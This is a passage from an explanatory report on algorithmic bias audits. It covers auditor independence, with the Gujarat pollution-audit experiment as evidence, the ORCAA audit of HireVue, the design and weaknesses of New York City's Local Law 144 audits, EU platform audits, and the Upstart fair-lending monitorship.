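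Outside auditors usually can't see a company's internal safeguards. Nobody testing pymetrics from outside could have discovered that a data scientist could skip the bias check, or that a colleague was supposed to review the work.

Auditors may also run legal risks. Many websites' terms of service forbid automated collection or fake accounts, and Eticas advises auditors to get legal advice and to drop an audit if they can't find a lawful way to do it. In the United States, researchers worried for years that breaking such terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who both later audited pymetrics, were among a group that sued the government over the law because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious accounts. In March 2020, a federal court in Washington concluded that their plan would not violate the Act. Companies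 could still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

Companies can cut off even lawful access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising using data from volunteers' browsers. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to follow public posts. Unless a law gives outsiders a right to the data, a company can end an audit by changing its product.

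### When an audit finds nothing

Because of these limits, an outside audit that finds bias usually provides stronger evidence than one that doesn't. The test with 20 people in each group detects a real 20-point gap 36% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. If the software was equally likely beforehand to have that gap or none, finding a gap raises the probability that it is biased from 50% to about 88%. Finding nothing lowers it only to about 40%.

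A larger test would make a clean result more convincing. With 500 people in each group, the auditor would almost certainly detect a 20-point gap, so failing to find one would be strong evidence that it wasn't there. But the result would still apply only to the people and tasks the auditor tested. If Buolamwini and Gebru had tested Face++ only on men, they would have found error rates of 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, and no sign that it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

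A clean result can also have more than one explanation. During the 2022 US midterm elections, Eticas trained nine fake TikTok accounts to show different attitudes to migration in cities with different politics, and collected 1,620 recommended videos. It found little difference between the accounts. The *Wall Street Journal* and the misinformation tracker NewsGuard had earlier found that TikTok picked up new users' interests within a couple of hours. Eticas suggested that TikTok had changed its system in the meantime, but the fake accounts may also have failed to behave like real users, and an outsider cannot check which explanation is right. Nalbantova recommends publishing the method and repeating the audit, at least once a year for most systems and more often for social media.

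## Does it matter who pays the auditor and who controls the report?

Adversarial auditors find their own funding, while cooperative auditors often take a fee from the company they examine. That fee could lead an auditor hoping for more work to report a better result than the evidence supports. It could also lead the auditor and the client to agree on easy questions before the work starts, so that even an honest auditor reaches a reassuring answer. The strongest evidence that payment arrangements can bias findings comes from pollution control in India.

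### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 a court in Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average. At most plants this was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

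With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For those plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
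- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. The table shows the share of particle readings from chimney smoke that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
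|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on more honest firms joining the experiment.

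About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely threatened to close a plant for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the plant's power when readings were more than ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

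The experiment can't show how much the payment change achieved by itself, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central fund would have a reason to please them. Without re-measurement, auditors might have taken the higher fee and reported as before. Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

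These results concern bias within a fixed scope. The authorities had already set the pollutants, the limits and the format of the report, so plants couldn't bargain over them. Plants could still avoid the audit by not submitting one, and about 30% did so each year. The new system did not clearly change that share.

### What carries over to algorithms

A company that commissions an algorithmic audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and receives the report, as the plants in Gujarat did. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could attract clients in either market. But there is no comparable evidence that algorithm auditors invent their results.

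Checking algorithm auditors' work would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could sample the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Someone could similarly catch a false impact ratio by recalculating it from the hiring company's records. But no measurement can show whether the auditor should have compared Black women with white men, or tested a stricter cut-off. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas a commissioned algorithmic audit may go only to the client.

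Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and that the gains might fade if the checkers began colluding with auditors. They also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when auditors need time to learn a client's books. The same would apply to auditors who have to learn the code of a complicated system.

Letting a vendor choose its auditor can also distort the scope without any dishonesty. Suppose a hiring tool would pass an audit under 30% of the scopes that competent auditors might propose, and the vendor asks five auditors for proposals. The chance that at least one proposes a scope the tool would pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A vendor that has tested its own product can recognise that proposal and hire the auditor who made it.

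### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that records job interviews on video and scores the candidates. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, well known for criticizing algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), which HireVue released in January 2021, covers one use of one type of product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored candidates' recorded answers and their performance in games on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates got interviews, the lowest-ranked got rejections, and a person reviewed the rest.

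ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked people how the system might fail and what a failure would mean for them. The people it asked included company staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neurodivergent candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed on a list of repairs.

This approach uncovered at least one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause, and minority candidates gave more of them. HireVue then had the software score short answers too. That closed the gap in review rates, but ORCAA gives no figures on how those candidates then scored.

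The audit left out a good deal:

- ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue built to predict results such as sales or performance reviews.
- It did not look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).
- It considered whether the software predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would give, which is a different question from whether those scores predict success at work.
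- It accepted HireVue's word on which repairs the company had made.

ORCAA reports that HireVue's assessments comply with the four-fifths rule but gives no impact ratios for them. The only ratio in its report, 0.93, comes from an invented example.

ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", where "the assessments" meant the ready-made ones for early-career candidates. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the assessments" with "[HireVue] assessments", which sounds like a verdict on all its products. The next sentence said that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

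VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could read ORCAA's audit of HireVue. ORCAA didn't offer another way to get the report. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue's website for it. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticised the audit in a *Fast Company* article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler said he couldn't quote the relevant passages because he had been forced to agree not to share the document. Anyone who accepted the agreement could download the report, but critics who kept to the agreement couldn't quote ORCAA's wording alongside HireVue's.

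Engler accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing". He also objected that the audit had skipped the most criticized products, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. ORCAA recorded concerns about facial analysis and noted HireVue's plan to remove it from older models, but did not test the effects.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit and that he was proud of the outcome. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results reflected a lack of legal standards. He suggested that the law should require companies to disclose audit reports, as it does financial statements, but did not defend or criticise the press release.

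Accounts conflict over who narrowed the scope. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, which suggests that the company made the final choice.

The case is therefore evidence about scope and publicity, and it gives little reason to think that ORCAA falsified a finding. The most likely sign of the client's influence is the closing praise, where ORCAA says the voluntary audit is evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias". ORCAA had not tested this claim, and a company might also commission an audit for publicity.

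In a paper for Brookings, Engler points out that academics with other income carried out the more thorough pymetrics audit, while ORCAA, a firm that depended on its clients, audited HireVue. But two cases are too few to show that money explains the difference, especially since both companies paid for their audits. ORCAA usually interviews the people a system affects, so it might have taken a similar approach without a fee.

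Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, was kinder, calling the company a pioneer whose example others should follow. HireVue later commissioned a second audit with a different scope. That April, HireVue (2021) announced in a press release that Landers Workforce Science had evaluated its use of industrial psychology and found no weaknesses that critically undermined its approach.

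### What auditors say about their clients

The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, gives some idea of how common such terms are. Of its 152 respondents, 56 had worked on an audit and about 43 answered the main questions about obstacles. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing anything.

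Sixteen of 43 auditors said they could not publish a report, and 28 could not get companies to commit to fixing problems within a set time. The auditors ranked companies' reluctance and the cost of the work as the two biggest barriers. About 58% of contractors said they lacked necessary access to data or technical details, compared with 50% of auditors with no contract. Only 16 contractors and 11 uncontracted auditors took part in the survey, so the difference between those figures means little.

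In an interview for the survey, O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". She told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared learning of a problem they couldn't fix and losing "plausible deniability". Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, said she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock says contractors "almost always" sign non-disclosure agreements.

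This evidence concerns bargaining over whether an audit happens, what the auditor sees and who reads the result. It doesn't measure whether auditors slant their findings to please clients, and people might not admit to that in a survey.

If companies choose which audits to publish, the public can be misled even when every finding is accurate. Suppose 100 companies commission honest audits, and 70 systems pass. If all 70 of those companies publish their reports but only three of the other 30 do, the public sees 73 reports, 96% of them favourable. Before anyone knew the result, the pymetrics contract gave the university the right to publish, which prevented this kind of selection.

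Most respondents (82%) wanted the law to require disclosure from companies, but they were split almost evenly between publishing everything and publishing only key measures.

### Could auditors work for nothing?

Refusing the company's money would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But as the pymetrics auditors feared, it would also limit auditing to people with other funding, most of whom would probably be salaried academics or staff at well-funded charities. Small organisations representing the people affected would find it hardest to take part. The auditors' employers and donors would also influence which systems they examined.

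This is a good argument for paying auditors, but it doesn't show that the audited company should pay them directly. In Gujarat the auditors earned more than usual, and the plants had no say in who received the money.

### Proposed remedies

If a regulator or independent body assigned the auditor, companies couldn't shop for a lenient one or choose the proposal that suited them best. Someone would have to decide which auditors were qualified. Assignment wouldn't protect the scope if the company still wrote it, because the assigned auditor would be limited to the company's narrow set of questions.

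Companies could pay into a central fund that paid the auditors. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work, unlike the market price in Gujarat. Algorithms probably vary more than Gujarat's plants, most of which made textiles, so a flat fee would overpay for some audits and encourage auditors to cut corners on others. Basing the fee on the system's size and complexity would reduce that problem.

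Brookings recommends paying the auditor before the findings arrive, as pymetrics did. Credit rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. A client that pays upfront can't withhold the fee over a bad result, but the auditor may still hope for another contract.

Rules could require cooling-off periods, which bar auditors from working for a client for some time before or after an audit. Brookings goes further, saying the auditor should have no other financial relationship with the company. HireVue announced in its press release that it and ORCAA would "continue to collaborate", which such a rule would prohibit if the work was paid. The drawback is that the auditors who found a problem might be the best people to help fix it.

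A related idea is to make companies change auditors regularly. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the Act did not require it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, so rotation alone may achieve little while companies still choose the replacement.

Northeastern University published the contract and budget for the pymetrics audit, whereas ORCAA's report doesn't state what HireVue paid. Knowing the fee helps readers judge how much an auditor depended on a client, especially if they also know about the auditor's other work for that client. But disclosing it leaves the auditor's incentives largely unchanged.

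An independent body could oversee auditors by repeating a random sample of their audits, using records that companies had to keep, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. Accountants can be liable for negligence, but Brookings notes that an algorithm auditor who clears a discriminatory system is not, unless a contract says so. Oversight also depends on supervisors using their legal powers, and Brookings reports that the US accounting oversight board has made little use of its own.

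Accreditation has less support among people in the field. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 75 respondents ranked it last among their regulatory priorities. The paper recommends considering it but acknowledges that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups.

A supervisor that only repeated auditors' calculations would not notice when an accurate audit covered an unrepresentative product. It would also have to review the audit's scope and ask, for example, why HireVue's auditor examined the ready-made assessments and left out the custom ones.

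## What happens when a law sets the scope of the audit?

A legislature can stop companies and auditors from bargaining over an audit's scope by writing the scope into law. New York City did this for hiring software in 2021. It specified the audit's calculations in detail but left each employer to decide whether its software needed an audit, and few employers have published one.

### What Local Law 144 requires

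New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

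The law covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that rejects everyone a model scores below 50 therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the score and an interview equal weight apparently doesn't.

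For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven categories of race and ethnicity, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. The 2020 pymetrics audit had left out these combinations.

For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. The audit uses this cut-off even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. Since impact ratios often fall as the cut-off rises, the audit may report a better ratio than the employer's own cut-off produces.

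The law does not require a tool to achieve any particular audit result. In one worked example in the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. That ratio is unreliable because the sample includes only 12 Asian women, but even with a much larger sample, the employer could publish it and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, but adds that employers must still obey other laws against discrimination.

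### Whose applicants?

The auditor normally has to use records of real applicants, which is an improvement on pymetrics's pre-release tests, which used only past players. But employers that use the same tool can pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the department says the employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. Even an employer with three years of sufficient data may use a pooled audit. As the pymetrics records showed, a tool can pass on pooled data and still fail for individual positions.

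The rules' main worked example appears to merge records from different employers. A vendor gives an auditor data from "multiple employers", and the tool's results are presented as a single set, with no breakdown by employer or job. The tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rules contain no explicit instruction to merge the records, but an auditor who copied the example would publish no results for any individual employer.

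The example also contains a mistake. The table for race shows that the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants (50%), but the table for combinations of race and sex shows 172 of 395 (44%). Applicants of unknown sex can't account for the difference, because the first table has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections. With the second set of figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of the 0.97 shown.

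Only one impact ratio in the example falls below 0.8. It is 0.789, for Native American women, who account for 17 of the more than 2,500 applicants. An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a real report could leave this one out. It would still have to give the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for test data. It says auditors cannot use software to infer applicants' race or sex.

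BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* reports an audit of HackerRank's own testing, which used inferred labels for sex and race. The auditor wrote that the data was "likely to be considered 'Test Data'" but noted that this was up to the department. It also warned readers to interpret the results in light of the dataset's limits, but said, "Our opinion is not modified with respect to this matter."

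### What the law leaves to the company

Of the eight decisions behind an audit, the law fully settles none, though it comes close on the groups.

| Decision | What the law settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether outcomes differ by sex, race or ethnicity | Whether the employer's use of the tool falls under the law; whether the tool predicts job performance; its effects by age or disability |
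| Criterion | The impact ratio | What counts as a bad result |
| Groups | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | Whether to omit ratios for categories under 2% |
| System and data | Records of real applicants, if there are enough | Which employers, jobs, regions and years to include; how to create test data |
| Tests | A minimum set of calculations | Any further tests |
| Access | Nothing specific | What the auditor sees of the system |
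| Payment | The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and how much |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | Whether to publish the full report |

The employer or vendor makes most of the remaining choices, sometimes with the auditor. For example, the employer may limit the data to one region or period, although the summary should explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

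The city doesn't approve or assign auditors. An auditor can't work for the employer or vendor, or have helped develop or distribute the tool, but a company can still ask several firms for proposals and pick the one it likes best.

### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Eighteen employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

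The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of hourly workers. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants.

The students found no report for about 95% of these employers, but the study can't establish how many of them broke the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have finished an audit and kept it private. It may also have posted a report where the students couldn't find it. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer.

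Outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers were using covered tools. If 20 were, including the 18 with reports, then 90% of the employers subject to the law had published an audit. If 200 were, the share was 9%. Outsiders can therefore count reports but can't calculate how many employers are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

Employers' answers don't settle whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. If so, the law changed its behaviour without producing a report. A published report doesn't prove that the law applies either, because one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

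### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. The results of a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), seem quite different. It collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent and many reports omit some of them, but the difference in counting still explains much of the gap. One low ratio in a report is therefore weak evidence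 of discrimination by itself, especially if the group is small.

On the other hand, published reports may make the tools in use look better than they are. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with low ratios before their search began, although the employer may have stopped using the tool. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

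Missing data is a further problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. They calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate by imagining that everyone with missing data belonged to that group:

lowest possible rate = people selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (people selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

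In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool had selected none, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it had selected all 250, the Black selection rate would be 66%, higher than the white rate.

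Under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. These figures suggest that many of the published passing results depend on what happened to people the audit couldn't classify, but neither is an estimate of how many tools were biased.

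Some audits had little to do with real hiring. At least one used randomly generated scores for applicants, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. In more than half of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rules require.

Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools appeared to share some underlying results. Pooled data might explain this, and the rules allow it, but a job seeker reading one of those reports couldn't tell how much of it concerned the company they were applying to.

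### What the auditors say

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations, interviewed more than a dozen auditors and other experts about the law. Groves (2024) reports in *Code & conduct* that auditors found the calculations easy but had trouble getting the data. Many employers didn't record applicants' race or sex, and some believed this meant they couldn't be biased. One company told its auditor to assume a 50/50 split between men and women. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, although the city forbids this.

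Vendors could also be an obstacle. The law puts the duty on employers, but the vendor that built the software often holds the records. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the records. Groves says lobbying helped move the duty from vendors to employers while the city was drafting the law.

Employers also had a financial reason to keep bad results private. An interviewee with experience at a vendor said everyone was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8, since it could give grounds for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines for ignoring the law come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. An employer with a poor result might therefore choose to risk the fines rather than publish it.

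The interviews offer some evidence in the law's favour. Auditors liked having a standard calculation, and some said their clients had adopted wider checks on AI that they might otherwise have skipped. Groves nevertheless concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. There is good evidence that the law failed to create a robust auditing system, but its effect on hiring is harder to judge because nobody has comparable records of hiring outcomes from before and after the law.

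### Enforcement by complaint

The city relies largely on complaints. The department asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, but someone whose employer illegally failed to send a notice will rarely know that a tool was involved. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, released a review of the department's work. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts audits under the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

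The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. These instances were unproven, and one company could account for several, but the large difference suggests that the department was missing cases even among companies it had chosen to check. It has since promised to look for violations more actively.

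More inspections would help only if inspectors could see how employers use their software. They can't tell from a company's website whether it gives a score more weight than an interview, because that depends on internal practice. A simpler definition, covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, would remove most of that uncertainty, but it would also require audits of some tools that barely affect decisions.

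### The European approach

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets a much broader scope for audits. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the "systemic risks" their services create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health. Under Article 37, an outside auditor examines each year whether the company has met its duties, including the risk assessment.

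The Act is stronger than New York's law in two respects. The company must give auditors access to the relevant data and premises, and the auditor must reach a verdict: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the verdict is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them.

However, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result. It also bars auditors who have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year, and stops any firm from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. In Gujarat, similar rules did not prevent false reports while plants chose and paid their auditors. That is a reason to check platform audits independently, but not evidence that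 platform auditors have misreported anything.

A broad question also leaves more room for interpretation. Anyone with the data can recalculate an impact ratio, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a platform has assessed its effect on elections properly. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, note that the Act doesn't specify how to assess complex and changing algorithms. They warn that traditional audit firms may turn the work into a standard routine, weakened by subcontracting and tight deadlines. They based this forecast on the law and on what audit firms were saying and selling while the industry was still taking shape. The Act gives approved researchers a separate route to platform data.

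### Meeting a standard and missing its purpose

A study of forensic DNA software suggests that detailed standards help with vague laws only if the standards require what their drafters wanted.

US crime laboratories use "probabilistic genotyping" software when a sample contains DNA from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence is if the suspect contributed with how likely it is if someone else did instead. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it and determine which kinds of sample it handles reliably. Courts rely on those limits, and some judges have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested.

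The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five laboratory reports on STRmix, a leading program of this kind. The paper judged that all five could count as compliant, yet none had used the software's observed failures to limit the types of sample it should analyse. Setting such limits was one of the standard's main aims.

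The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and, separately, to evaluate the information users enter. A laboratory can therefore measure accuracy using the true number of contributors, then separately test how changing that number affects the output. It does not have to measure how accurate the software is when analysts estimate the number themselves, as they must in real cases. Two of the five reports used the true number in their main tests. Using estimates instead could change the measured accuracy substantially, because in a third report, from New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures.

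The laboratories also didn't have to say beforehand what would count as failure. Maryland's state police laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Those rates might be acceptable for some purposes, but the report had not stated a maximum for either.

Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of each ambiguous requirement, so an official assessor might have failed some of these reports. Three of the five predated the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it. The developer says 91 US laboratories use STRmix, so these five reports may not be typical. The study shows that the standard's wording allows weak audits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it.

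The DNA standard has a clear purpose, but its requirements don't oblige anyone to achieve it. New York's hiring law has almost the opposite fault. Its formula is precise enough for anyone to check, but the law doesn't specify which results are bad or what should happen next. To avoid both faults, a rule would have to state what the auditor must measure, under what conditions of use, and what the company must do if the system falls short.

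### California's bills and the federal retreat

Two California bills from 2025 focus more on the auditor than on the test. One of them, AB 1405, as drafted that year, would require people who conduct AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report their misconduct. New York has no such register. Enrolment could help expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't widen the scope of a narrow audit.

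An early version of SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. Certifiers, rather than developers, would then choose many of the criteria. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, they would have a reason to seek the most lenient one, and the legal protection would make a weak certificate more valuable.

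Federal policy has meanwhile moved against disparate impact, the idea behind the impact ratio. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidelines, both described earlier, went further and challenged the legal basis of the four-fifths rule.

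The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection cited those guidelines when it adopted its formula, but it wrote the formula into the city's own rules, so the formula's legal force doesn't depend on them. The categories are more vulnerable to federal changes, because the law defines them using the race and sex data that employers must report to the EEOC. If the federal government ended that reporting requirement, the city might have to write its own list.

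With less fear of a federal investigation, some employers may be more willing to publish a ratio of 0.7. They may also feel less pressure to improve it, since the city sets no threshold of its own. However, the city's Commission on Human Rights can still act on discrimination complaints.

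## Can an auditor have inside access and still choose the questions?

Companies that open their records to auditors usually want a say in the questions, and laws that guarantee access often specify the questions too. A few arrangements have tried to give outsiders both the records and some freedom in how to use them. In the best documented one, a law firm chose its own tests of a lending company's model and found a racial disparity. But the company still decided whether to change the model, and the public never learned how large the disparity was.

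### Upstart agrees to a monitor

Upstart runs a US lending platform whose software uses applicants' credit records and education to predict who will repay a loan. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns for people with student debt, published what amounted to an adversarial audit. It requested quotes on Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker refinancing $30,000 of student loans, changing only the university. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

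Upstart replied that its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed during the two and a half months of testing, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. The Center disagreed. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports on the monitorship that followed, sets out both positions without taking a side. The Center couldn't settle the matter from outside because it had only 26 quotes and no way to rerun the model with everything else held constant.

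In December 2020 the Center, Upstart and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund signed the *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, to monitor Upstart's lending model. The agreement fixed the main question, which was whether the model disadvantaged any legally protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict as well. Upstart's critics therefore helped to set the scope, whereas critics had no such role in the pymetrics audit.

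The agreement let the monitor, Relman Colfax, choose the tests. The firm had to consult all three parties and consider their comments in good faith, but it could change its methods and had the final say on its reports. Upstart had to supply the data the firm needed, and its source code if the firm considered that reasonably necessary. Upstart paid up to $1.75 million, whatever the firm concluded, and couldn't dismiss it without good cause.

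In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over possible lending discrimination during the agreement, or to represent anyone else who did. They also agreed that the public reports would not include the model's specific test results. If Upstart broke the agreement, the groups could end it but could not go to court to enforce it, except to protect confidential information.

### What the monitor tested and found

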